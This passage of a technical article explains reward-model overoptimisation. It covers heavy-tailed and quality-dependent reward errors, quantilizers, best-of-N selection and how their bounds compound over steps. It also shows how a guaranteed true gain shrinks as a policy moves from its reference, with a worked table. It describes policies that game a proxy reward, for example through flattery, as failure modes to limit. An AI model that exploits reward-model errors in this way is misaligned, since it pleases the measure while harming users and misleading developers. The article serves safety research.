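In this example $\chi^2$ grows roughly in proportion to $t$, so a $\chi^2$ penalty would stop the policy. But with a still heavier tail, such as $1/t^{1.5}$, $\chi^2$ also shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. The standard deviation of the scores is then infinite, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound gives no protection either. Limiting the scores themselves, for example by clipping them to a fixed range, removes the heavy tail. This is a reasonable precaution for a chatbot, though Kwa and colleagues warn that it would make a stock-trading agent ignore huge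 gains and losses.

The reward models tested showed little sign of heavy-tailed scores. A 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the scores looked approximately normal. A direct search for texts with extreme scores found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. This text was so improbable under the language model that a policy producing it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from that model, yet would raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it could have missed more extreme ones.

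Light-tailed errors can still lead to poor results if they depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality has a standard normal distribution. Responses within one standard deviation of average quality have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The reward model is unbiased at every level of quality, yet the very highest scores come almost entirely from near-average responses with large positive errors. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore brings average quality back to that of the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why optimising real reward models eventually lowers quality even though the tails look light.

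### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits the ratio $L$ directly. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced her paper on it in *New paper* (2015). The motivating case is an agent whose stated goal omits something its operators care about, such as a stock-trading agent that is told to make money and ignores whether it causes a crash.

A $q$-quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their reference probabilities. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, it follows that

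$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[L\,c]\le\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[c].$$

If the reference policy's hidden costs average 0.001, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ has an average hidden cost of at most 0.1. To calculate this bound, the developer needs to know only the reference policy's average, not which actions are costly or what they have in common. The quantilizer has the highest proxy reward of all policies that keep $L$ at or below $1/q$, because it puts as much probability on the best-scoring actions as the limit allows.

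This protection is strongest against harms that the reference policy almost never causes. Ryan Carey's *when to use quantilization* (2019) suggests that people may forget some failures when writing a reward function, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Flattery violates that assumption. If each flattering response has a hidden cost of 1 and the reference policy flatters 20 percent of the time, the bound for $q=0.1$ is 2, which is useless because the cost cannot exceed 1.

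Picking the best of $N$ sampled responses also keeps $L$ at or below $N$, so it satisfies the bound with $q=1/N$. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer this way from a model trained on human text, but expresses doubt that the result is worth the computation. The number of samples grows as $1/q$, while the selection they provide grows only as $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, so a hundred samples provide fewer than seven bits.

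Applying the rule separately at each step weakens the bound. If each of $T$ choices can become $1/q$ times as likely, a whole sequence can become $(1/q)^T$ times as likely. With $q=1/2$ and ten steps, that factor is 1,024, compared with 2 when the rule is applied once to whole sequences. Suppose harm occurs only when two successive actions are both in their top eighth. Under a reference policy that chooses the actions independently, harm occurs once in 64 pairs. A quantilizer with $q=1/8$ at each step causes it every time, whereas one that ranks whole pairs and samples from the top eighth causes it at most once in eight.

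When prompts are separate and their costs add up, each prompt's expected cost becomes at most $1/q$ times as large, and so does their average, even if every prompt shares the same reward error. The factor can compound to $(1/q)^T$ when actions change which states come next, or when the harm depends on a combination of actions. For costs that add up over the steps of an agent's task, the developer can restore the factor of $1/q$ by requiring $\mu_\pi(s,a)\le\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)/q$ for the occupancy measure as a whole. With known transitions, this only adds linear constraints to the linear program for a robust policy.

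### What the reference policy has to provide

None of these bounds applies to behaviour that the reference policy never shows. Where $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is zero, no data constrain the true reward, and the adversary in the max-min problem can make it arbitrarily low. Liu and colleagues left such cases out of their worst-case returns and reported how often they occurred. In traffic, ORPO spent 0.04 percent of its time in states and actions unseen under the reference policy, and the max-min policy spent none. In the pandemic and glucose tasks they detected no unseen behaviour under any policy, but they note that their network may have failed to recognise it.

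A language model gives every text some probability, so $L$ is never infinite, but $\chi^2$ can be very hard to measure. If one response in a thousand has become a million times as likely, those responses add 1,000 to $\chi^2$. A batch of 200 responses has an 82 percent chance of containing none of them, which would make the estimate far too low.

The bounds based on correlation also require a value for $r$. Liu and colleagues chose it by training at several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case return, which is weak evidence of how good the proxy is. A better method, which they also propose, is to collect trusted labels on the reference policy's responses and calculate a confidence interval for $r$. With 100 independent labels and a measured correlation of 0.8, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. Using the lower end reduces the guarantee at $\chi^2=2$ from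 0.20 to 0.02. If the trusted labels are biased towards flattery, as the raters' are, the measured correlation is too high and the interval does not account for this error.

Staying close to the reference policy also limits the possible gains. The table shows the max-min bound for quantilizers, assuming normally distributed scores and $r=0.8$. The expected gain is what the policy would achieve if selection were unrelated to the part of the true reward that the proxy misses.

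| Fraction kept, $q$ | $\chi^2$ | Proxy gain | Expected true gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 1.09 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 1/5 | 4 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 0.26 |
| 1/10 | 9 | 1.75 | 1.40 | −0.06 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 2.67 | 2.13 | −3.62 |

The guarantee is highest when the policy keeps about the top third of responses. Keeping only the top 1 percent would more than double the expected gain. But even if the reward model has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward, those responses could still be disastrous, because they make up only 1 percent of the data used to calculate the correlation.

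A developer can move the policy further from known behaviour in several short moves. After each one, experts label a sample of the new policy's responses, the developer measures $r$ again, and the new policy becomes the reference for the next move. Each move gains less than the last, because the selected responses have similar scores and the proxy is worse at telling them apart. Under the table's assumptions, keeping the top third lowers $r$ from 0.80 to 0.58, so the next move has to be shorter or the developer has to improve the reward model first.
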